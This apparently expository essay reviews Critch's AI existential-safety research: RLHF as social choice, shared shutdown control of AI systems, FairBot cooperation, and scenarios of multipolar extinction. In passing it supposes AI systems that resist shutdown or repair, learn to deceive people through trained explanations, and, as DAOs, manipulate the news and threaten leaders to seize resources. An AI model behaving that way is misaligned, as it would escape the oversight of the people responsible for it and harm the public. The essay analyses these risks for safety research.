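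This works for people who steer a shared robot through tasks they care about. It does little for a chatbot whose developer pays people to compare answers, because those people do not have to live with the answers they choose. Fickinger and colleagues proved that even if everyone is honest and never makes a mistake, a robot that only ever sees people's first choices can keep making bad decisions for the group. It cannot tell from two people's first choices that both would be almost as happy with the same third option.

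### Combining many people's preferences in language models

Critch rated computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one decision, far above most other fields for existential safety. Researchers now apply it to language models, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits one reward function to all their comparisons, and further training steers the model towards answers with a high reward.

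*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot" in this process, because the training formula combines people's judgements by some rule even if nobody deliberately chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not optimise society's preferences.

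Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether RLHF at least gives users a high average utility. They say that it fits the model to a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's comparisons. They assume that a real user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

where u is that user's utility, between 0 and 1, and β measures how consistently users pick what they like better. If β is 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. When the difference is only 0.4, the user still picks the better one 88% of the time. So comparisons barely distinguish a strong preference from a moderate one.

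This can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.4 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins about 53% of comparisons, so the reward function favours it. But B has the higher average utility, 0.40 compared with 0.24 for A.

Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They prove that if each user makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. With β at 5, users may get only about 40% of the achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a mix of answers no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, reaches this limit. RLHF's distortion is at least about β. When training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require,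 this distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the pairs for comparison are chosen badly.

These worst cases do not show that today's users lose this much. The question is also disputed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a response whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Other work deals with people who give false comparisons on purpose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others submit. A looser version, approximate strategyproofness, allows a small gain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one approximately strategyproof method, the Median-of-MLEs. Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. If three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and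 24 degrees, the third can raise the average from 20.7 to 22.7 by claiming to want 30, but the median stays at 20. The 2026 paper's main example of a fully strategyproof method, as one would expect from Gibbard's 1978 theorem, is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn by lot.

Developers can avoid the vote by personalising the model for each user. But this returns to one-to-one delegation and does not help with decisions that affect everyone, such as what a model should refuse to tell anybody.

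### Sharing control of one system

A rule for combining preferences is of little use if the partners cannot oversee the system. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger give two main reasons for sharing control. First, rivals who can share a system have less reason to race each other. Second, a group might accept some risk to the public to advance its own political agenda, and a partner who does not share that agenda has strong reason to object. They warn that joint control can also go wrong, for example if the partners fall into groupthink or collude against everyone else.

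One of Critch and Krueger's research directions is privacy for the committee in charge of an AI system. A member who suspects that the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because if the others vote against it, the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop. Critch and Krueger suggest training systems to ignore a committee's private discussions even if the systems get access to them, using techniques like those that stop algorithms from discriminating. But the committee might never notice a leak, and if this training later failed, the system could use everything it had gathered.

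Another research direction is predicting what the committee would decide in a much longer meeting, which a system may need to do to follow brief instructions well. Critch and Krueger admit that this conflicts with privacy and could make the members easier to manipulate.

Critch and Krueger also want AI to help committees with disagreements. In theory, disagreements about facts should be easy to resolve. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners must agree if they start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and conclusions. Scott Aaronson later showed that they can come within a margin ε of agreement by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, which is only 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. Real committee members start from different assumptions, so Critch and Krueger also look for plans that people can accept while they still disagree. They suggest negotiable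 reinforcement learning as one tool for this.

Shareable execution control gives each party some direct control over whether the system runs. The simplest version is a computer that starts only after several people have entered their passwords. Each party could also keep a physical component that the system needs to run. The parties must decide whether any one of them can stop the system alone or all must agree. Suppose five overseers act independently. If any one of them can stop the system, and each does so by mistake on 1% of days, it will stop needlessly on about 5% of days. If all five must agree, and each recognises a real emergency 80% of the time, they will stop it in only about a third of emergencies.

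These controls don't require a theory of the model's goals, so they could work for today's models as long as no copies run elsewhere. But anyone who can switch off a system that society depends on can threaten to do so. Critch and Krueger see this as a general argument against creating systems whose sudden shutdown would harm many people.

### Many people and many systems

When several parties have their own systems, each also needs information about the others' systems. Critch and Krueger suggest identifying the resources, such as data and processing power, that a developer would need to build prepotent AI, so that outside inspections could start before any developer has them. Many American farming regulations similarly apply only to farms above a certain size. But finding the right threshold by experiment would be dangerous, and publishing a threshold would encourage developers to stay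 just below it.

They also want AI systems to learn the unwritten rules of the society around them. They consider self-driving cars a good place to start. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep the manufacturer's customers, respect the people in other vehicles and avoid adding to traffic jams.

Another research direction is preventing people from modifying a safe system into a dangerous one, for example by making its code hard to understand. Developers of open models give up this protection. The same techniques could also help an uncontrollable system prevent people from repairing it.

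All these are research proposals rather than proven methods, and a stable arrangement may not always exist. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) considers principals who each direct their own team and rely on its reports. In one example, two principals never settle on their instructions, because each one's best instructions depend on the other's and they keep changing them in response. A 1982 theorem by the economist Roger Myerson guarantees only a weaker kind of stability, which he called a quasi-equilibrium.

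### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs have an advantage over people here because they can show each other exactly how they make decisions. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which two programs read each other's source code before making a single move. A simple program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation.

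Critch's more robust program, FairBot, searches all mathematical proofs up to a certain length for one that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This may be surprising, because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

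The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if statement p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If p is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate too, which makes p true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove p, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

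Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, which is unrealistic for actual computers. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. His version also applies to two differently written programs if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

The result requires each program to read the code its opponent will actually run and to prove things about it. Today's language models meet neither condition. Companies keep the inner workings of many models secret, and a firm could show its rival one model and then run another. Even with full access, no one has a practical way to prove what a model with billions of learned numbers will do in a negotiation. If future systems overcome these obstacles, the public may not always benefit, since two companies' programs could use the same method to agree on higher prices.

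People could be less attractive partners than machines because they cannot publish their source code, are slower and may make worse decisions. Critch and Krueger illustrate the danger with a small-business owner who starts a blog. To keep up with competitors in Google's rankings, she lets a specialist firm design the layout, then choose the headlines and eventually write entire posts. Every step makes commercial sense, but she loses her role as a writer.

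The last research direction in ARCHES is therefore the search for human-compatible equilibria, roles in which there is little or no incentive to replace a person with an AI system. A trivial example is a game that rewards only human players. For other cases, Critch and Krueger propose modelling the person as a program and checking whether either side would gain by replacing its program after seeing the other's. If neither would, and the program modelling the person predicts their behaviour extremely well, the relationship between the person and the AI system should be stable. However, a program that predicts the person that well could probably also do their job.

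## The research priorities drawn from the framing

Critch set out research priorities in two documents in 2020. ARCHES lists 29 possible directions without ranking them, while his November post scores ten fields in which researchers were already publishing.

### How the 29 directions fit together

Critch and Krueger sort the research directions by kind of delegation and by the human ability each would improve. The table shows how many directions fall under each heading.

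| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Critch and Krueger list only four directions under multi/multi delegation, although they thought researchers had neglected it. This is partly because they put each direction under the earliest heading where it would help and leave readers to infer its later uses. For example, methods for explaining an AI system's decisions come under single/single comprehension, but rival governments could also use them to check each other's systems.

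Critch and Krueger expect discoveries about simpler cases to help with harder ones. Research on one person and one system should help with the two mixed cases, and research on those should help with the multi/multi case. Within each kind of delegation, comprehension should help with instruction, and both should help with control. But progress on an easier problem will not by itself solve a harder one.

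If engineers find a reliable way to see why a neural network made a decision, they might adapt it to interpret the messages two AI systems send each other. A company could then arrange its systems like a corporate hierarchy, with some acting as middle managers that send readable summaries upwards. People in the hierarchy could answer the systems' questions and correct their mistakes. Critch and Krueger would rather have people at most or all levels than only at the top. This would preserve jobs and skills, and the law already has ways to hold individuals in a hierarchy responsible.

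One direction with less obvious connections is a theory of what a reasoner with limited computing power can and cannot do. A law student with a poor memory who fails an exam probably lacked the ability, while a brilliant student who fails may have lacked interest. An AI system that learns people's preferences from their behaviour has to make the same distinction, or it will mistake inability for a wish to fail. The same theory could help inspectors estimate how much computing power a system would need to become prepotent.

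Critch and Krueger describe problems in single/multi control but suggest no research directions for it. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be unsafe for a whole fleet, just as a hospital can cope if one doctor takes a sick day but not if all of them do. A partial shutdown could be even worse, because the systems still running may depend on the ones that have stopped, just as a pilot can normally take off safely but not when the air traffic controllers are on strike.

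### Research that helps and products that harm

Critch and Krueger warn researchers against simply starting with the easiest case, although the flow of discoveries might suggest it, because the benefits of research are distinct from the benefits of deployment. If a breakthrough in single/single delegation leads several companies to release powerful assistants, it gives multi/multi researchers something to build on, but it also immediately creates a multi/multi situation that nobody designed the assistants for. The same discovery can therefore advance the science and make the world more dangerous. Society usually learns from premature releases, but it could not learn from one that caused extinction.

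Critch and Krueger warn that single/single research in general could encourage development races and human enfeeblement. It could also create false confidence, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones.

Some directions, such as teaching AI systems to model what people believe, carry more specific dangers. An AI medical assistant with this ability could infer that a doctor who prescribes penicillin does not know about the patient's allergy. But a system that can model beliefs can also work out how to deceive people. It might even absorb humanity's written knowledge in a usable form, which would remove one of the main barriers to prepotence.

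Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement. If regulators publish all their verification tests, developers may fix only the faults that the tests detect, so Critch and Krueger want regulators to keep some tests secret when the stakes are very high. They see few dangers in research on corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown, except that people may too readily assume that a solution will work on stronger systems.

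One research direction is to classify and detect the relationships that form between AI systems, such as conflicts and coalitions. Negative results can also be useful here. If relationships between nearly prepotent systems turn out to be too complex to make safe, researchers could advise the world to build at most one such system, or none. Researchers can therefore study multi/multi delegation without wanting a multipolar world.

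Critch and Krueger admit that the reasons for some directions directly conflict with the reasons for others. They suggest that the list is at best a hedged portfolio and that researchers may have to stop work on some approaches early. ARCHES is therefore more useful for generating projects than for choosing between them.

### Critch's scores for ten existing fields

Critch was willing to choose in his own post. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made essentially no allowance for other researchers' opinions. He gave each field three kinds of score:

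- Helpfulness is how much new contributions to the field would help existential safety. It takes account of everyone likely to use the results, so probable misuse lowers it.
- Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from the field.
- Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the world needs. A fashionable field can still be neglected in this sense.

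The table gives Critch's scores out of ten, with neglect as he judged it in 2020. "Zero" means the simplest case the field studies involves no humans.

| Field | Kind of delegation | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
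| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Critch lists the fields from least to most socially complex and says this order roughly matches the importance of the problems they address. But the helpfulness scores do not consistently rise with the number of people and systems involved. Interpretability ties for first place although it needs only one person and one system, while multi-agent reinforcement learning involves many systems and scores 2.

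A field's helpfulness varies more with the number of humans than with the number of AI systems. Average helpfulness is 2 for the three fields with no humans, 4.75 for the four with one human and 7 for the three with several. It is 4.5 for the eight fields with one AI system and 5 for the two with several. The number of humans still leaves a lot unexplained, since fields with one human and one AI system range from 1 to 8.

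### Governance demands

Critch explains much of this pattern by arguing that today's technical research can best help existential safety by preparing for future regulation. He uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on developers to make AI produce or avoid some effect on society, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not cause human extinction." Consumer demand, by contrast, concerns what buyers want for themselves. Critch saw Twitter's policy of protecting civic integrity as a response to a governance demand from its employees and the society around it.

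He wanted researchers to anticipate, legitimise and fulfil the demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years. Anticipating a demand means starting work before politicians ask for a solution. Legitimising it means making it widely known that the demand is likely to become a legal or professional standard. Fulfilling it means producing methods that companies can use.

Research can help legitimise demands on companies because lawmakers and professional bodies usually want a requirement to look technically achievable. If the necessary methods are ten years away, a company can claim, sincerely or not, that nobody could comply. That claim is harder to defend once the methods exist, and harder still once a competitor has adopted them. Critch insists that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because false promises would make later assurances less credible.

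He called this the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety. This view helps explain why he rated interpretability and fairness well above preference learning. Regulators and the public were already asking for systems they could understand and that treated people fairly. He expected demand for computational social choice to follow.

### The fields with the highest scores

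Accountability research aims to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch begins the case for it by comparing technology companies with drug companies. A drug company that wants to make synthetic viruses must be certified, follow standard safety procedures and admit outside auditors. In 2020 a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in its own laboratory without such requirements. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the US government had become less permissive. But the order concerned who could use finished models, and Critch was also worried about what companies build in private.

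He thought rules about data would not be enough, because a company with enough computing power might develop dangerous abilities without anyone's personal data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. He hoped that researchers who objected to "black box" products would start to object to "black box" companies too. That hope is speculative, and he gave a second reason in case it fails. In an economy full of AI services, automated accountability could detect pollution or extreme resource use caused by many systems together. He scored the field's educational value at only 3 because little technical work existed.

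Interpretability makes the reasoning of AI systems easier for people to understand. It should help developers avoid misjudging what they have built, and help outsiders object to a system's principles before those principles cause harm. Critch thought its most important use might be cooperation between rivals. Two countries are more likely to agree on limits for military or economic AI if each can check what the other's systems are doing. This is why interpretability can score 8 in a ranking motivated by multi/multi problems, even though the field is about one person and one system.

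The score is high given the dangers Critch and Krueger describe in ARCHES. Better tools for understanding AI could let engineers build much more complex systems, including some that the tools cannot explain. Training a system to give explanations that people find convincing could also teach it to deceive them when it has made a mistake. Critch said he might become less enthusiastic if the field came to serve mainly commercial or military goals.

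### Algorithmic government

Computational social choice scores 7 because of a longer-term forecast. Critch expected that once AI that reliably serves individual users had spread, society would become much harder to understand and events would move too fast for people to monitor. People would then need algorithms to keep the combined behaviour of all the other algorithms compatible with human wellbeing. Critch called this "algorithmic government".

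He considered the objection that people could agree to slow down instead. He accepted that this was possible in principle but doubted that existing laws could stably manage a world economy full of such systems. Still, he did not want computer scientists to discard those laws, which he thought were much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively propose. He hoped more influence would go to the researchers who best understand how hard it is to turn a society's values into code. He thought computational social choice was the most mature field of this kind, though still far from ready.

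Critch also rejected the idea of leaving these questions to future AI systems. If people have not studied how to make collective decisions, they will have trouble telling whether an AI system's answer is reasonable.

ARCHES makes the idea of such government more concrete by describing "existential safety systems", organisations of people, machines or both whose main purpose is to protect the whole public. One might watch for factories that could easily produce a destructive technology, and another might help to issue shutdown commands to dangerous AI systems. Whoever controlled these organisations would have great power, and Critch and Krueger expect countries to insist on a share of control. Algorithmic government is supposed to provide coordination, but countries would first have to coordinate to set it up, and Critch and Krueger warn that if they cannot agree, nobody may build the safety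 system at all.

### The fields with the lowest scores

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI agents by trial and error in an environment they share. Critch gave it 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. The most promising projects teach separately trained agents to cooperate when their tasks put them in competition, since this might prevent conflicts that harm bystanders. But machines that cooperate well with one another could also exclude people. Critch gave the area 6 for educational value because it shows researchers how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

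The boundaries between fields affect these scores. In the comments under Critch's post, Sammy Martin described his research on how learning agents behave under different voting rules and asked whether such work also counted as computational social choice, and therefore deserved a higher priority. The gap between 2 and 7 is thus a poor guide for projects that combine the two fields.

Out-of-distribution robustness is a system's ability to work properly in conditions that differ from its training. Critch scored it at 1 because he expected progress to bring AI products to market sooner, a claim that Christiano disputed. Critch also thought that people in the field rarely considered the structure of society or the consequences of what they were helping to build.

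Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, also scored 1. Critch expected companies to use it to model customers just well enough to sell them products and advertisements. He extended the criticism to alignment research in general, because faster progress would leave governments less time to agree on treaties before powerful systems arrived.

He knew that this would be unpopular on a website devoted to alignment. He wrote that in 2011 he had come to believe that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, which many AI researchers then considered premature. In 2020 he worried that the success of alignment would similarly create a need for "AI civility", and that many alignment researchers were dismissing this work as premature.

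Critch gave agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions, only 3 for helpfulness because its results could do great good or great harm, not because the field is useless. Raymond Arnold, who comments as Raemon, was surprised that a single number stood for such a mixed judgement. Critch advised applying the field's insights to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability.

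### From a research result to an enforceable rule

The demand that chatbots must not deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human is too vague to enforce as stated. A chatbot that plays a human character in a story at the user's request is probably acceptable, while one that claims to be human when a lonely user sincerely asks is not.

Researchers could first have people label many conversations as acceptable or deceptive. Developers could then train a model on those labels, as they do in RLHF, and test it in conditions that the training did not cover, such as other languages or weeks-long conversations. If the method worked, lawmakers could set a limit, such as one deceptive answer per 1,000 sincere questions. An auditor who asked 3,000 representative questions and found no deceptive answers could be 95% confident that the model met this limit. Before the research, a company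 could have argued that nobody knew how to comply.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not. People injured by a violation can sue. A company can comply with the notice requirement without any advance in AI research, but a notice does not stop the model from claiming to be human afterward.

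Koen Holtman made a similar point in reply to Critch in 2020. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of which contained AI. Such companies must document how they develop and test their products, regulators can audit the records, and a product that fails cannot go on sale. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same system to other powerful AI without waiting for better interpretability, fairness or accountability methods. He therefore ranked those three fields lower than Critch did.

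Critch's argument is strongest when a lack of technical knowledge prevents a rule. Lawmakers already know how to require notices, records and inspections. Requiring that a model never manipulate its users would be much harder, because they would need a way to detect manipulation. Another commenter asked Critch for detailed examples of future demands that would have to wait for research. Examples would make Critch's post more persuasive, because how much his priorities matter depends on how many such demands there are.

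### Filan's objection: some demands are unjust

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan thought Critch viewed real-world governance demands too favourably. Established companies can capture a regulator, which then treats them leniently and hinders new competitors. People may also regulate activities they neither understand nor want to allow. A researcher who makes such rules easier to enforce could do harm without reducing the risk of extinction.

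Filan also criticised Critch's praise for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Critch had said that the law established humanity's bargaining position towards technology companies, at least in Europe. Filan replied that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe. He argued that boards already make companies serve some interests of some people, that the law makes them serve other interests of other people, and that whether this is an improvement depends on the details.

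Filan conceded to Critch that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help existential safety, even if many of their demands on other issues were bad. He reasoned that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, and that outsiders may judge a company's technology more objectively than its employees do.

Critch answered that he valued the GDPR because it started a process in which governments decide what AI systems may know about people, and not merely because people had demanded it. Later rules could restrict what systems do with this information, for instance by banning its use to manipulate users. He defended fairness research in a similar way, saying that its definitions of fairness might not be ideal, but that it had made technical researchers think about the subject, and that people fight less when they consider things fair.

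Critch rejected Filan's analysis but agreed with his conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands and not assume that most demands are legitimate. His post had already recommended focusing on demands that would help to stabilise society. But Critch gives researchers no method for judging which demands those are. His hope that governments will improve an imperfect first law is also weakest in the case Filan describes, because companies that have captured a regulator will resist changes that hurt them.

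### Shah's objection: the lowest-scoring fields would meet the demands

Rohin Shah, who wrote about the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, accepted Critch's view of the risks for the sake of argument but still disagreed with the scores. He expected most governance demands to be about properties of AI systems, such as fairness, that people can describe but cannot easily define. Developers would have to work out which behaviour has the property, train their systems to behave that way and make sure they still do so in new situations.

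Shah called the training step the specification problem, meaning the problem of how developers can reward a system for a desired behaviour. He pointed out that most of the papers Critch had listed under preference learning dealt with this problem. Research on out-of-distribution robustness is meant to make the behaviour last in new situations. So Critch had given 1 out of 10 to the two fields that Shah considered among the best ways to meet governance demands. The chatbot example above follows Shah's method. He had predicted that within a decade this method would almost always prevent language systems from passing as human.

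Critch did not reply to Shah in the comments. Another commenter, William_S, offered one possible defence. He thought fairness and social choice would both need preference learning, because people's ideas of fairness probably have no simple formula. But he could accept that companies would develop these methods anyway, for their own reasons.

That would be a good reason for a researcher to work on something else, but it does not justify a low helpfulness score, because Critch scored neglect separately. If fair or accountable AI depends on preference learning, the field is helpful even when companies pay for it. Critch could still argue that the harm from faster deployment cancels out this benefit, but then his score of 1 depends on how much the field speeds up deployment and how dangerous that is.

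## Stories of human extinction with no single culprit

In November 2020 Critch argued for research on the society-wide effects of AI, but he gave no concrete example of how those effects could cause extinction. Four months later, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) supplied several, in stories where humanity dies out because of AI although no person, company or machine is the main cause. Critch mostly left out solutions because he thought people should be able to recognise a danger before they know how to remove it.

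### The Production Web

Version 1a of the main story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, messages and personal relationships to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts at work. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that automate little of their decision-making fall behind, so companies feel strong pressure to automate more.

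Highly automated firms also negotiate faster and more inventively, and they start to trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a group with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they start with materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Eventually the group, which Critch calls the production web, can operate without any outside input. One of the firms develops an "engineer assistant" that writes software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

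Each firm's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its actual objectives are large, opaque networks of numbers that developers tuned for business success when management software was new.

At first people benefit because the firms sell them many cheap goods. But banks run by humans are too slow for the firms, which switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that ordinary payments leave, and they learn little from audits. Even board members cannot tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because the test in competition law is consumer welfare, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

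By the time everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too widespread, well defended and important to daily life to stop. The firms no longer need to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, until humans can no longer survive.

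Critch explains how automation spreads in more detail than how firms turn against people. He never describes a specific decision by a firm to abandon its owners, and critics replied that such a firm would simply be misaligned with its owners.

### Other routes to the same ending

Critch then changed some details but kept the outcome. In version 1b, software replaces engineers before managers. Companies use a coding assistant to produce automated negotiators, and one firm later builds a "manager assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software.

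In version 1c, some banks adapt by automating and keep the firms as customers, so regulators can still track the firms' money. The regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what each firm spends and how its objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the firms and everybody who depends on them. This version is the most useful for thinking about policy because the regulators fail even though they have good information.

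Version 1d takes about two years. A fictional company invents a currency called GasCoin and, to encourage people to use it, releases free software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are organisations that run on code instead of managers. The main events are:

- Day 60: dozens of DAOs are arranging deals between companies and taking a share of the profits.
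- Day 90: many of them can predict the behaviour of human institutions very reliably, including the stock market. Some soon run anonymous news sites, where they leak true information that makes companies readier to deal with them.
- Day 150: they have agreements with almost every major company.
- Month 12: robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, ten times the world's previous rate of urban construction. Many homeowners receive free cars or yachts so that they will not ask for regulation.
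- Year 2: a DAO persuades every nuclear power to give up its weapons, after armed drones have visited some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

Each of these factories produces five more per day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, a single factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs divide the planet between them to avoid conflict, and people die out as in version 1a.

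The fast version fits Critch's purpose less well than the others. Its DAOs manipulate the news and threaten heads of state, so it resembles a conventional story of machines seizing power, except that it involves several groups of machines.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what the stories have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It involves many agents and tends to continue regardless of which agent carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front tends to choose the way, but the group still arrives when people change places. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

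Critch thinks that a robust process probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects room temperature. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition. A firm that keeps its human managers is slower and has higher costs, so it loses customers until it automates or closes. Either way, automated firms end up with the business. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether old banks automate or new payment systems replace them. Someone who has identified the loop can therefore predict the general direction of events without knowing the details.

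Explaining the extinction by the combined behaviour of many agents suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against marginalising or killing people, while explaining it by competitive pressure suggests reducing that pressure and giving firms more cooperative ways of dealing with each other. Critch compares these explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body at different levels. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

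Suppose one developer puts strict limits on when its management software can replace people. Its customers may lose business to firms whose software has no such limits, and the production web forms without them. A rule that binds every firm would avoid this, but someone has to get every firm and every country to accept it. Critch also acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable and what evidence would convince an industry that a new arrangement is more cooperative.

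He credits several forerunners. One is the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" (2016), a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually disregards human values. Another is "structural risk", Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's term for danger that comes from the relationships between agents. He adds that some RAAPs are good, and endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find solutions to AI risks.

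The four versions illustrate robustness but are not evidence for it, because Critch wrote them all and chose the ending in advance. They show only that he could imagine several routes to that ending.

### Flash War

In Flash War, a military example, Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, both set their systems to respond to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, people read the system's output and decide whether to retaliate, but they have public orders to do so just as completely. A malfunction misinforms one of the teams and again starts a war that kills everyone.

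Critch accepts that these wars are also accidents, and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But a false alarm is this dangerous only because both countries answer major threats with major threats. Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a false alarm that starts a war. Over 50 years, the chance of war is about 10%. Engineers could reduce this to about 1% by making both systems ten times more reliable. An agreement to wait for confirmation could also help, by giving both sides time to discover a false alarm before either fires.

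Critch thinks a fast war may be more likely to end in extinction than a slow one, because a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to intervene. But he thinks a slow war might also end in extinction, if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots until nobody was left.

The process may be less agent-agnostic than Critch suggests, because people can refuse to do what a machine would do automatically. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false. The humans in version 1b have no such doubts, which is possible but not inevitable.

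### How efficient do firms have to be?

Adam Shimi, who mentored people in alignment research, called the post one of the most important ever written on how AI could lead to disaster, because it shows that disaster does not require a single agent to take over the world. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reprints his review. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the biggest problems do involve agents and that the post distracts from them.

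Shimi nevertheless found some of the assumptions unconvincing. When a reader asked which ones, he cited Critch's assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Shimi countered that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a change they dislike. He expected that more work on the stories could deal with most of these factors.

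The objection matters most for when the web becomes self-sufficient. Automated factories still depend on people if they need human miners or human-run power stations, so a few industries that are slow to automate could delay the outcome for everyone. But even if competition favours automated firms only slightly each year, they may eventually replace the rest. In that case, inefficiency would help only if governments used the extra time it gave them.

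### A classification by who is responsible

Two years later, Critch and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, included the Production Web in a wider classification. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) covers all society-scale harm from AI, whereas ARCHES covered only extinction. To avoid gaps in their list, they borrowed a method from safety engineering and asked a series of yes-or-no questions about who created the technology and what the creators expected.

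| Type of harm | The technology's creators |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A unified group expected no major effect on society |
| 3. Worse than expected | It expected a major effect, but no substantial risk |
| 4. Wilful indifference | It expected a risk of harm but did not intend any |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | It intended harm and is not a state |
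| 6. State weaponisation | It intended harm and is a state |

Critch and Russell's real example of type 1 is the 2010 flash crash, in which American shares lost more than a trillion dollars in value within minutes before people reversed the damage. They also tell a smaller-scale story than the Production Web, in which employers use a free algorithm to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed. The new arrests appear on social media, the algorithm learns from them, and those people become even harder to employ. Each user has a limited and understandable purpose, but together they cause some of the crime they were trying to avoid.

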